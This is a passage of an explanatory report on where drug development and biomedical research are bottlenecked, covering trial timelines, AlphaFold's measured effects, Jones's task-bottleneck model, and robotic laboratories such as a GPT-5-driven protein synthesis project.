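# Bottlenecks between AI capability and delivered medical and scientific benefits

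## The steps between an AI result and a treated patient

Artificial intelligence (AI) models already predict the shapes of proteins, propose molecules that might act on them and read medical images. Before a proposed molecule can become a treatment, someone has to test it in the laboratory, in animals and then in people. A regulator has to approve it, a company has to make it, an insurer or health service has to pay for it, and doctors have to prescribe it. Any of these steps can be the bottleneck, meaning the one that limits the whole process, so that speeding up the others gains little.

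Where the bottleneck lies matters to the dispute over slowing AI. Some people say that slowing AI would lead to more deaths by delaying cures. Others answer that trials and manufacturing are what hold up cures, so slowing AI would do little harm. Who is closer to the truth depends on how long each step takes, why it takes that long, and what exactly would be slowed.

### From a prediction to an approved drug

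An imaginary tablet that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure might begin with a model's prediction that a certain molecule will block an enzyme that narrows the blood vessels. Chemists have to make the molecule and check in cells that it blocks the enzyme. They then alter its structure, usually many times, until the body absorbs it well and it does not affect other proteins. Researchers next test the drug in animals to find out what it does to a living body and at what dose it becomes harmful.

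In *Drug Development*, a study for the US Department of Health and Human Services, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) estimate that this stage takes 31.2 months on average, counting from the first synthesis of the compound. The search before synthesis also takes time. Santoro (2026) reports that it has traditionally taken four to six years to go from choosing a target in the body to having a candidate ready for safety tests, compared with about eighteen months at Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI.

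Before anyone takes the tablet, its developer must send the animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, which has 30 days to object. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the three phases of human trials that follow. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can learn what dose the body tolerates. In Phase 2, researchers give it to up to several hundred patients and look for side effects and early signs that it works, but the trials are too small to prove a benefit. Phase 3 trials are meant to provide that proof, with 300 to 3,000 patients. The developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before applying for approval. FDA staff then judge the evidence on safety and benefit, and an inspection of the factory confirms that the company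 can make the drug properly.

Sertkaya and Berger's averages across all diseases are these:

| Step | Patients per trial | Length in months | Months until the next step begins | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | – | 31.2 | 31.2 | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 27.8 | 16.6 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | – | 16.2 | 16.2 (to approval) | 88.3% |

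Developers often begin one phase before the previous one has finished, so the steps take less calendar time than the sum of their lengths. Adding the months from each start to the next gives a little over seven years from the first human dose to approval, and nearly ten years from synthesis to approval. The review figure includes the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions, so it does not measure the agency's speed alone.

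CBO's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025), a letter from the budget office of the US Congress, also gives about seven years from Phase 1 to approval. This isn't an independent estimate, because it comes from other work by Sertkaya. IQVIA, a firm that sells data and trial services to drug companies, reports a higher and more recent figure, a median of 10 years of clinical development in 2025 (IQVIA, 2026). It attributes this to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between trials. The gaps alone grew by three months that year, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Sertkaya and Berger drew their durations from drugs developed between 1989 and 2017, so ten years is probably the better guess for a drug that enters trials today.

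Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 12.5 percent chance of reaching the market, and one entering laboratory and animal testing an 8.5 percent chance. Most people in the field use a round figure of 10 percent for drugs entering trials. That rate has not improved in a long time. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered the published failure rates since 1963 and found that between about 80 and 91 percent of drugs entering trials failed throughout that period, with the worst figures in the 2000s and 2010s. It attributed 77 percent of failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work, did harm, or did not behave in the body as hoped. The true share may be higher, because the paper classed every undisclosed reason as "non-biological". Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, which is a reason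 for care with their conclusions about animals, but less so with their counts.

The odds of passing any single step are much less certain than the overall figure. For heart and circulation drugs, the group that includes the imaginary tablet, the estimates that Sertkaya and Berger collected for passing Phase 2 range from 24.1 to 65.7 percent. The highest comes from Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, who used records on more than 21,000 compounds because they thought earlier samples were small and open to selection bias. For Phase 3, the FDA guide gives a pass rate of only 25 to 30 percent, compared with 65.5 percent in Sertkaya and Berger. The FDA figure is hard to believe because, combined with the guide's own rates for the earlier phases and the usual odds at review, it would mean that 5 or 6 percent of drugs entering trials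 win approval, which is below the whole range that Filipova and colleagues found.

Not every drug that stops has failed a test. Before each phase the company decides whether to go on, and Adams (2025), in *CBO's Model of Drug Development*, writes the decision as an inequality. The company starts Phase 3 if

*p* × *R* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *R* the revenue the drug would earn over its life and *C* the cost of the phase. Adams discounts later money at 8.6 percent a year, so a dollar of revenue ten years away counts for about 44 cents today. A drug can therefore be perfectly good and still go untested, if the trial is long or expensive enough.

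These figures also show that making drugs more likely to work is different from making them arrive sooner. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi discuss an Anthropic model released with the promise of tools for designing drugs ten times faster. They write that if the whole path sped up that much, ten to fifteen years would become little more than one. If only the laboratory and animal stage became ten times faster, the time from synthesis to approval would fall from 9.8 years to 7.4, based on Sertkaya and Berger's averages. If AI instead picked drugs so well that every one passed Phase 2, the share of drugs entering trials that reach patients would rise from one in eight to about one in three, but each trial would take just as long.

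### After approval

Approval lets a company sell a drug but doesn't ensure that pharmacies can stock it. Tablets are relatively easy to manufacture, but medicines made in living cells need specialised plants, and a company has to decide whether to build one before it knows whether the drug will be approved. In many countries, a public body also weighs the drug's price against its benefit before the health service will cover it. Companies choose which countries to apply in first.

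Access to new drugs varies by country. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, but only 53 launched in the United States. Thirty of the 79 reached patients in China alone. According to EFPIA (2026), the European drug industry's trade body, 77 percent of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021 had reached Europe, compared with 38 percent of those it approved in 2025. Part of that gap exists because companies have had four more years to bring the 2021 drugs to Europe.

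Doctors are slow to take up a new drug, even when it is on sale and someone pays for it. Adams tracked the US revenue of brand-name drugs by years since launch. Among the better sellers, yearly revenue kept rising for ten to fifteen years, and for the top fifth, at least fifteen. Revenue measures use only roughly, because prices change and companies win approval for additional diseases. Still, a drug that needs a decade of trials may need another decade to reach most of the people it could help.

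### What a trial measures

The length of a Phase 3 trial depends heavily on its endpoint, the outcome it counts. A *clinical endpoint* is something patients care about in itself, such as survival or, for the imaginary tablet, a stroke avoided. Few people in a trial have a stroke in any one year, so researchers must follow a large group for years before the treated and untreated patients differ by more than chance. A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker that researchers can measure early and that regulators accept as a predictor of the clinical endpoint. One example is blood pressure, which falls within weeks of starting an effective drug.

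A drug can improve the marker without helping the patient, so regulators want good evidence of the link before they accept a surrogate, and for many diseases nobody has found one. Private research spending seems to be higher where surrogates exist. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, cites a 2015 comparison of cancer drugs. About 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers rested on short-term surrogates, against roughly half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research spending. Those diseases differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits Adams's inequality, because a shorter trial costs less and brings in revenue sooner.

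Wider use of surrogates would not speed up development in every case, however. Sertkaya and Berger estimated the savings from ten possible reforms, and this one ranked second to last, cutting average development costs by 13.3 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for simpler trial plans. The gain is probably large for slow diseases and almost zero for those in which the clinical outcome shows up quickly.

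### Fixed lags, capacity limits and backlogs

A step can be slow because of a fixed lag or a capacity limit, and air travel involves both. A *fixed lag* is a waiting time that each product must pass through, however many others are waiting. An eight-hour flight, for example, takes eight hours whether the plane carries ten passengers or three hundred. A *capacity limit* is the most a step can handle in a given time, such as 60 passengers an hour at a check-in desk. If 50 people arrive each hour, hardly anyone waits. If 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 an hour, and after two hours it holds 60 people, the last of whom will wait an hour. Those 60 are the *backlog*, the passengers or products that are waiting because more arrive than the step can handle. A second desk would clear the queue but would not shorten the flight.

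The years that researchers spend waiting for strokes to occur are a fixed lag, while the number of hospitals able to run a trial, or of patients willing to join one, is a capacity limit. Drug review can be either. It is a fixed lag in the budget office's estimate of what would happen if the FDA took nine months longer over each new drug application. In the first year, the FDA would approve only three months' worth of drugs. After that, each drug would still arrive nine months late, but the yearly number of approvals would return almost to normal, with a long-run loss of about 2 percent because longer development costs more. Epstein and Niazi worry that review will become a capacity limit if AI leads to more drug candidates than the FDA can handle.

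This difference affects how much benefit would be lost by slowing AI. If each result takes a fixed time to reach patients, a delay in AI delays treatment by the same amount, but if results are already waiting in a backlog, treatment may not be delayed.

### What "slowing AI" could mean

People who argue about slowing AI often have different policies in mind. One is to halt frontier development, the training of general AI models more capable than any that exist. The chemists working on the blood-pressure tablet would keep all their current tools but go without any help stronger models might have offered.

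A halt to deployment would let developers go on training new models in private, but nobody outside could use them, and a strict version would also withdraw models that people already rely on. Teslo notes that AI tools already help with drafting submissions to regulators, choosing trial sites and matching patients to trials. Under the strict version, a drug company would lose that help at once, even for drugs in Phase 3.

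A halt could also cover specialised biology models, which are trained on data such as protein structures and cannot write a letter or a computer program. This would affect the imaginary tablet at its first step, the prediction that the molecule would block the enzyme. A rule that applied only to general models would let developers keep improving the specialised tools used for that step.

From here on, unless otherwise stated, a *slowdown* means a deliberate delay of frontier development that leaves existing models in use and does not affect specialised biology models.

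## AlphaFold: what happened when one research step became almost free

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where other molecules can attach to it. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing its activity, so chemists who know the shape can design a molecule to fit. In 2020 the AI company Google DeepMind showed that its model AlphaFold 2 (AlphaFold for short) could predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, almost as accurately as an experiment. This made a slow and expensive research step nearly free, and there are now several years of data on what happened to the steps around it.

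### What AlphaFold predicts

Finding the order of a protein's amino acids is cheap because a cell's DNA encodes it, but finding the protein's shape by experiment is expensive. Researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, or photograph frozen copies of it with an electron microscope, and then work out where the atoms are. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that this can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more for a single protein. Since the 1970s, researchers have published the structures of around 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1 percent of those whose amino acid order they know.

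AlphaFold uses evolutionary evidence to predict a protein's shape. It compares the protein with related proteins from many other organisms and looks for amino acids that tend to change together from one species to the next. Two amino acids that do this are probably close to each other in the folded protein, and enough of these pairs leave few possible shapes.

Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have invited predictions of protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. They treat a score of 90 as matching the accuracy of an experiment. Until 2016 the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

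DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. A year later it added predictions for almost every known protein, more than 200 million, each with a confidence score. Anyone can download them for free. More than three million researchers in over 190 countries have done so, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*, a post on a website for biochemists.

### What changed in research

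Free predictions have not so far replaced the expensive experiments. Hill and Stein counted the structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for experimental results, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits hardly changed after AlphaFold arrived.

Experimenters instead use the predictions as a starting point. Turning X-ray data into a structure is easier with a rough model, which researchers used to borrow from a similar, already solved protein. NBER's summary of the study, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, reports that among proteins with no solved relative, the share of structures that began from a rough model rose by 21 percentage points, and by the end of the period more than half used one from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein add that the experiments may continue partly because established scientists prefer the work they trained for, and that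 better prediction models may still replace the experiments.

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than other structural biologists did. This finding and the earlier result can both be true if the researchers who adopted AlphaFold were already unusually productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to account for this, but say they cannot rule this out, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the tool. The total number of structures is therefore a better guide to AlphaFold's overall effect, although nobody knows what the total would have been without it. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published *AI in Science*, had support from Google DeepMind but says it kept full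 control of the method and the report.

The effect on other areas of biology is easier to isolate. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins whose structure experimenters had already solved. The predictions added little for the solved proteins, so those proteins can serve as a control group. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to that group. The comparison measures only the gap between the two groups, so some of the difference may come from biologists switching from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

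One of Hill and Stein's examples is the work of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led the team to suspect that it did so through a group of three sperm proteins, one of which nobody had connected with reproduction before. The team then confirmed this with experiments.

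Drug research has not followed yet. An early step in drug discovery is testing which small molecules attach to a protein, and a public database called ChEMBL collects the published results. Hill and Stein found no increase in these tests for the newly predicted proteins in the three years after AlphaFold's release. Their estimate is noisy, and drug companies never publish much of this work, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a hint of an effect, as papers that build on AlphaFold were almost twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. However, the researchers who used AlphaFold did not see an increase in clinical citations across their work.

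### What a structure leaves unknown

The history of saquinavir, the first approved drug to block HIV's protease enzyme, shows how knowing a protein's structure contributes to drug development. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers found that the virus could not produce infectious copies of itself when mutations disabled this enzyme. This was good evidence that a drug blocking the enzyme would help patients, and it gave structural biologists a reason to find the enzyme's shape, which they reported in 1989. Chemists then designed molecules to fit into it. The FDA approved one of them, saquinavir, in 1995, after regulators had created faster procedures for AIDS drugs.

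AlphaFold might have saved the work of finding the enzyme's shape, but it could not have shown that the virus needs the enzyme, how the liver would break down the drug, or whether patients would live longer.

For many diseases, the evidence linking a protein to the illness is much weaker than it was for HIV. Researchers can switch off a gene in cells or mice, but people may respond differently, and often nobody finds out until a trial. The imaginary blood-pressure tablet could fit its enzyme perfectly and still fail because blocking that enzyme prevents too few strokes. Filipova and colleagues' count of biological failures includes drugs that failed for this reason. Knowing a protein's structure more accurately doesn't help if the drug targets the wrong protein.

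AlphaFold's predictions are also incomplete. DeepMind designed it to predict one shape for each sequence, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), although researchers can often get it to produce others. Many proteins change shape as they work, and a drug may attach to only one of those shapes. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together.

### Isomorphic Labs and its trial dates

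DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn such predictions into medicines. The company works on drugs for Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson. It also designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to take these through early human trials before licensing them.

Its predictions have kept improving. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that in a test on molecules unlike those in the training data, Isomorphic's newer system placed the molecule correctly about half the time, and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter. The newer system also estimates how tightly a molecule will attach, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making.

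Isomorphic Labs' clinical trials are behind schedule. Hassabis said in 2025 that the company would have drugs in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive results from tests before human trials, but gave no starting date for trials. No drug had yet entered trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026).

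One company's delay is weak evidence, especially since the November announcement included no reason for it. The cause could be chemistry, animal tests or a decision to wait for a better candidate. Drug companies normally take about five years to find a candidate ready for safety tests, and Isomorphic had to build its tools first. Still, excellent predictions and $7.7 billion in total funding have not yet produced a drug that anyone has taken in a trial.

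### Amodei's forecast

AlphaFold does one thing, but a general model that could plan experiments, interpret them and invent new methods might speed up far more of biology. Dario Amodei tries to estimate the speedup in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he is more careful about limits than the essay's title suggests.

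He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. To ask what it could achieve, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. In the same way, the *marginal returns to intelligence* are how much faster a task goes when the intelligence applied to it increases and all else stays the same. Amodei lists five things that can keep these returns low:

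- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
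- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He argues that intelligence can get around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing tests in cells that replace slower tests in animals.

Amodei guesses that such AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of the AI's arrival, about a tenfold speed-up. His main reason is that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent matters more than luck or long experiments. Some could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit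 genes with it.

He also thinks many of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI could pursue them at the same time. But he doubts AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments must follow others and each takes time. He expects trials to add about a year for drugs that work very well.

The argument about talent is weaker than it looks. Historians of science mostly write about the clever people whose ideas worked, not those who were just as clever but spent a decade on something that didn't. Past success also brings money and good students, which would help the same people succeed again even if luck played a large part.

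Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, and it solved a problem that researchers had failed to solve for decades. Hill and Stein's results show that solving one problem may do little for the later steps. This doesn't refute Amodei, because he is talking about AI that does nearly everything biologists do, but his forecast then depends on how much of that work AI can take over.

### Jones's model

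The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this into mathematics. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. "Machines" here includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The effect of better AI then depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly a slow task holds back the others. The last of these is the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta). In simplified form,

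rate of progress = *A* × (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ),

where *r* is the output at each task and *A* stands for everything else, including how hard further progress has become.

The formula computes a kind of average. When θ is 1, it gives the ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, in which low values count for much more. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and one output then grows without limit. The ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean stays below 2. As θ falls further, the result gets closer to the lower of the two outputs.

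Jones assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people in the most productive way. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on labour, so he often sets the machines' share at one-third. With θ = −1, he finds that progress would be only 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do.

The calculation is like one for a commute of 20 minutes by train and 40 minutes on foot. If the train ride took no time, the commute would take 40 minutes instead of 60, making it 1.5 times as fast. Perfect machines would speed up research by the same factor, because with θ = −1 the machine tasks account for a third of what limits its speed. They would also free the third of the budget that the laboratory spends on machines. If it spent that money on people, it could buy 1.5 times as much human work. Multiplied together, the two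 gains would make research 2.25 times as fast.

Even this is generous, because much of the non-labour money pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI performed only half of the machine tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains are possible if machines also take over work that people do now. If people keep a fraction *h* of their present tasks and machines are infinitely good at everything else, the ceiling with θ = −1 is

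1 / (⅔ × *h*)².

When machines take over 25 percent of human tasks, *h* is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4 times the present rate. At 90 percent, it is 225 times. A tenfold gain requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks, however well they perform them. Machines that take over more tasks can produce that gain without being infinitely productive. Jones calculates that they would need to be about 100 times as productive as today if they took over 60 percent of tasks, and about 10 times as productive at 80 percent.

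The ceilings depend heavily on θ. Jones's formula gives these values when machines start with one-third of spending:

| Human tasks that machines take over | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −½) | θ = −1 | Slowest task sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 27 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 3,375 times | 225 times | 15 times |

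Researchers can estimate θ by observing how results change when the quality of one input changes and the others stay the same. If a big improvement in one input barely helps, θ is low. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor did this in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that θ was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. Their data came from differences between human researchers, so applying the result to AI is a big extrapolation.

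Jones also suggests a rougher test, based on what happened when machines became vastly better than people at some important task. Economists can now do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as fast. He describes AlphaFold similarly, as a huge gain at a narrow task that does little by itself to speed up drug design. These examples support a low θ, but they can't distinguish −1 from, say, −2.

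### Progress per dollar and progress per year

Jones's model measures how much progress a research budget buys, not how long a particular result takes. In the model, a laboratory that doubles its spending on a task doubles that task's output. But extra money does not shorten a fixed lag, such as the years researchers must wait for strokes to occur in a trial.

A fourfold gain in progress per dollar could therefore mean four times as many new drugs for the same money, each taking as long to develop as a drug does today. Patients would eventually have many more treatments, but the first would arrive no sooner. Jones's figures also describe the initial gain, which shrinks later if new ideas become harder to find as a field advances.

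This helps show where the disagreement with Amodei lies. He also forecasts a tenfold gain, which by Jones's numbers would require AI to take over about half of what human researchers do. Amodei thinks of AI as a virtual biologist that runs experiments by controlling robots or telling people what to do. But in Jones's terms, an experiment that a technician carries out on a model's instructions is still partly a human task. If hands-on work makes up more than half of biology, Amodei's forecast fails unless robots can do a good deal of it. Because he predicts progress in years, his forecast also requires waiting times to shrink, or enough projects to run in parallel that the waiting matters less.

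### The contrast with mathematics

Pure mathematics consists almost entirely of thinking, so Jones expects that very capable AI could speed it up enormously, while drug development might gain only modestly. Events since he wrote fit that expectation. In 2026 AI models settled several major open problems in mathematics, and nobody had to run experiments or follow patients for years. A proof is finished once it is correct, and if its author writes it in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

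Such a result may still take a long time to improve anyone's life. In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines passing through it. CT scanners, which use this kind of calculation to turn X-rays into images of the inside of the body, first reached patients in the 1970s. Building them required computers, as well as engineers and doctors who wanted such a machine. A faster algorithm could be useful within weeks, because programmers can add it to existing software. But many famous problems attract mathematicians because they are deep or beautiful, and their solutions may never have a practical use.

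Fast progress in a few fields also improves people's lives less than one might hope. Jones points out that bottlenecks exist between fields as well as within them, so the economy as a whole depends most on the areas that improve slowly. He thinks health is similar. If a new drug saves someone from heart disease, they can still develop cancer or dementia, so a much longer healthy life would require progress against many diseases, including the ones that take longest to study.

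## Robotic laboratories and the time living things take

Amodei's forecast depends partly on machines taking over the hands-on work of biology. Robots have moved liquids around laboratories for decades, but people decided what they did next. In a few laboratories, an AI model now designs a batch of experiments, robots carry them out, and the model uses the results to design the next batch. This can remove many human delays, but cells still take as long to grow.

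### A cheaper recipe for making protein

In 2025 OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model, since superseded, to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The model searched for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*).

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its DNA into bacteria or other cells and waiting for them to grow. In cell-free synthesis, they break the cells open and mix the contents, called lysate, with DNA, salts, an energy source and other ingredients, and the mixture makes the protein. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict. The researchers chose a test protein that glows green, because a machine can measure the amount of protein from its brightness.

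GPT-5 designed the experiments for plates of 384 tiny wells, with four copies of each of 78 mixtures on every plate. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots then filled the wells, kept them warm, measured the glow and returned the data to GPT-5. The project completed six rounds in six months. Smith and colleagues give the total as 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in one passage and 36,000 on 580 plates in another, without explaining the difference.

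The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram. The previous record, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, was $698. The new recipe also produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

People still did much of the work. They picked the problem and the measure of success, wrote the robots' instructions, and prepared and loaded the materials. When GPT-5 flagged large differences between copies of the same mixture, Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several of them. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 specified, switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. Even the record price comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. In the robots' plates, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre.

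This makes it hard to say how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after GPT-5 had received internet access, data analysis tools and Jewett's paper, along with the better DNA and lysate. Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). But GPT-5 had proposed one of Jewett's main savings, replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, before it saw his paper.

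The prices that Smith and colleagues use suggest that people also helped lower the cost by choosing smaller amounts of lysate and DNA than Jewett used. Those two ingredients made up more than 90 percent of the cost of Jewett's recipe. The robots normally added the same reduced amounts to every mixture, which accounts for about five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre. GPT-5 contributed by finding other ingredients that got more protein out of less lysate.

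The recipe also works less well for other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve of them, a standard test showed only six clearly, and a more sensitive one detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system. OpenAI and Ginkgo sell the technology involved, so they have reason to present the project favourably, but they have been fairly open about its limits.

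### Where the six months went

GPT-5 took about an hour per round to analyse the data and design new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Most of the mixtures then needed a fixed 20 hours to react. When the laboratory was busy, limited capacity sometimes kept them in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

Even at 31 hours a round, six rounds would take less than eight days. Smith and colleagues do not break down the rest of the six months, but it must include running hundreds of plates through the machines, buying ingredients and fixing problems that required people. A model that ran ten times faster would have saved only a few hours. A better model might have saved much more by needing fewer rounds or less help.

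Cell-free synthesis is also an unusually quick kind of biology. Ginkgo had to grow bacteria to make the lysate, but it could do that in bulk beforehand. Researchers studying how living cells respond to something have to wait for the cells each time. Yeast can divide about every 90 minutes, while many human cells in a dish take around a day. A mouse pregnancy lasts three weeks, and a study of ageing in mice can take more than two years.

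Some robotic laboratories work with living cells. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. Its AI proposes questions about the yeast, recommends experiments and interprets the results. Ross King, who leads the work, expects such laboratories to study biology much faster than people can today, with people still setting the priorities and overseeing the ethics. Yeast is a good choice because it grows quickly, whereas the same system would spend most of its time waiting if it worked on mice.

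### A formula for the time that remains

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, express the problem as a formula:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + incompressible time.

*Compressible time* is spent on work that AI or robots could do faster, such as reading papers, planning experiments or moving samples. *Incompressible time* is set by biology, such as the weeks a tumour takes to grow. It plays the same role as the walk in the commute in Jones's model.

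Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, and 3 of those 12 are incompressible. If AI doubles the speed of everything it can, the thinking takes 12 months and the compressible laboratory work 4.5. Adding the 3 fixed months gives 19.5. If thinking becomes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, those parts shrink to about a week and eleven days, and the project takes 3.6 months. The full set of results, in months, is:

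| | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking at today's speed** | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **Thinking 2 times faster** | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **Thinking 100 times faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The bottom left figure shows the effect of very capable AI without better robots. The project would take about a third as long as it does now, and nearly all of that time would be laboratory work. Even with infinitely fast thinking and robots, it would still take 3 months, so the greatest possible speed-up is twelvefold.

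A project that spends more time waiting on biological processes gains much less. If 9 of the 12 laboratory months could not be shortened, instead of 3, the largest speed-ups in the table would still leave 9.4 months, less than a fourfold gain.

The example also relies on optimistic assumptions about institutions. Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as thinking, which AI might do 100 times faster, but much of that time is spent waiting for other people. They cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. If 6 of the 24 months of thinking were actually spent waiting like this, and nobody shortened the waits, the project would take about 9.5 months instead of 3.6. People could choose to shorten these delays, though, unlike the time a tumour takes to grow.

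### How far to trust the speed-ups

The figures of 100 and 25 come from the upper end of 20 speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues found in 16 publications. Many of these compare AI with a slow or doubtful baseline. One compares the 8 minutes a system took to write a Wikipedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. Another comes from a company that rents out a robotic laboratory and claims to produce data 90 times faster than usual, but by its own count the time to publication only halves.

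Reported speeds can also leave out the work of checking results. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials, works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, though students sometimes have to log in at night when a rack jams. In a 2023 paper, the laboratory reported making dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

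Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the 100-fold and 25-fold figures. Each had led a study published in a leading journal and judged whether such speed-ups would have been possible in that project. All seven who answered the question on designing experiments thought the figure too high. Seven of eight thought so for carrying out experiments, and the same number for coming up with hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork, with four of seven finding the figure plausible for ethics approval and four of eight for writing up the results.

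The eight researchers then rated twelve possible limits on the gains. All of them rated the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as a limit, with two calling it moderate, four major and two crucial. Scientists have to learn what a tool can do, connect it to their equipment and decide when to trust it. One researcher pointed to the high initial cost, which a laboratory would pay only if it were very confident in the results.

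Eight people are too few to support firm conclusions, and researchers who agree to a survey about AI may not be typical. They could only guess what future AI could do, so their answers are most useful on how they spent their own time. Their projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, but they spent a similar share of that time thinking, 73 percent compared with 67.

### More experiments or faster ones

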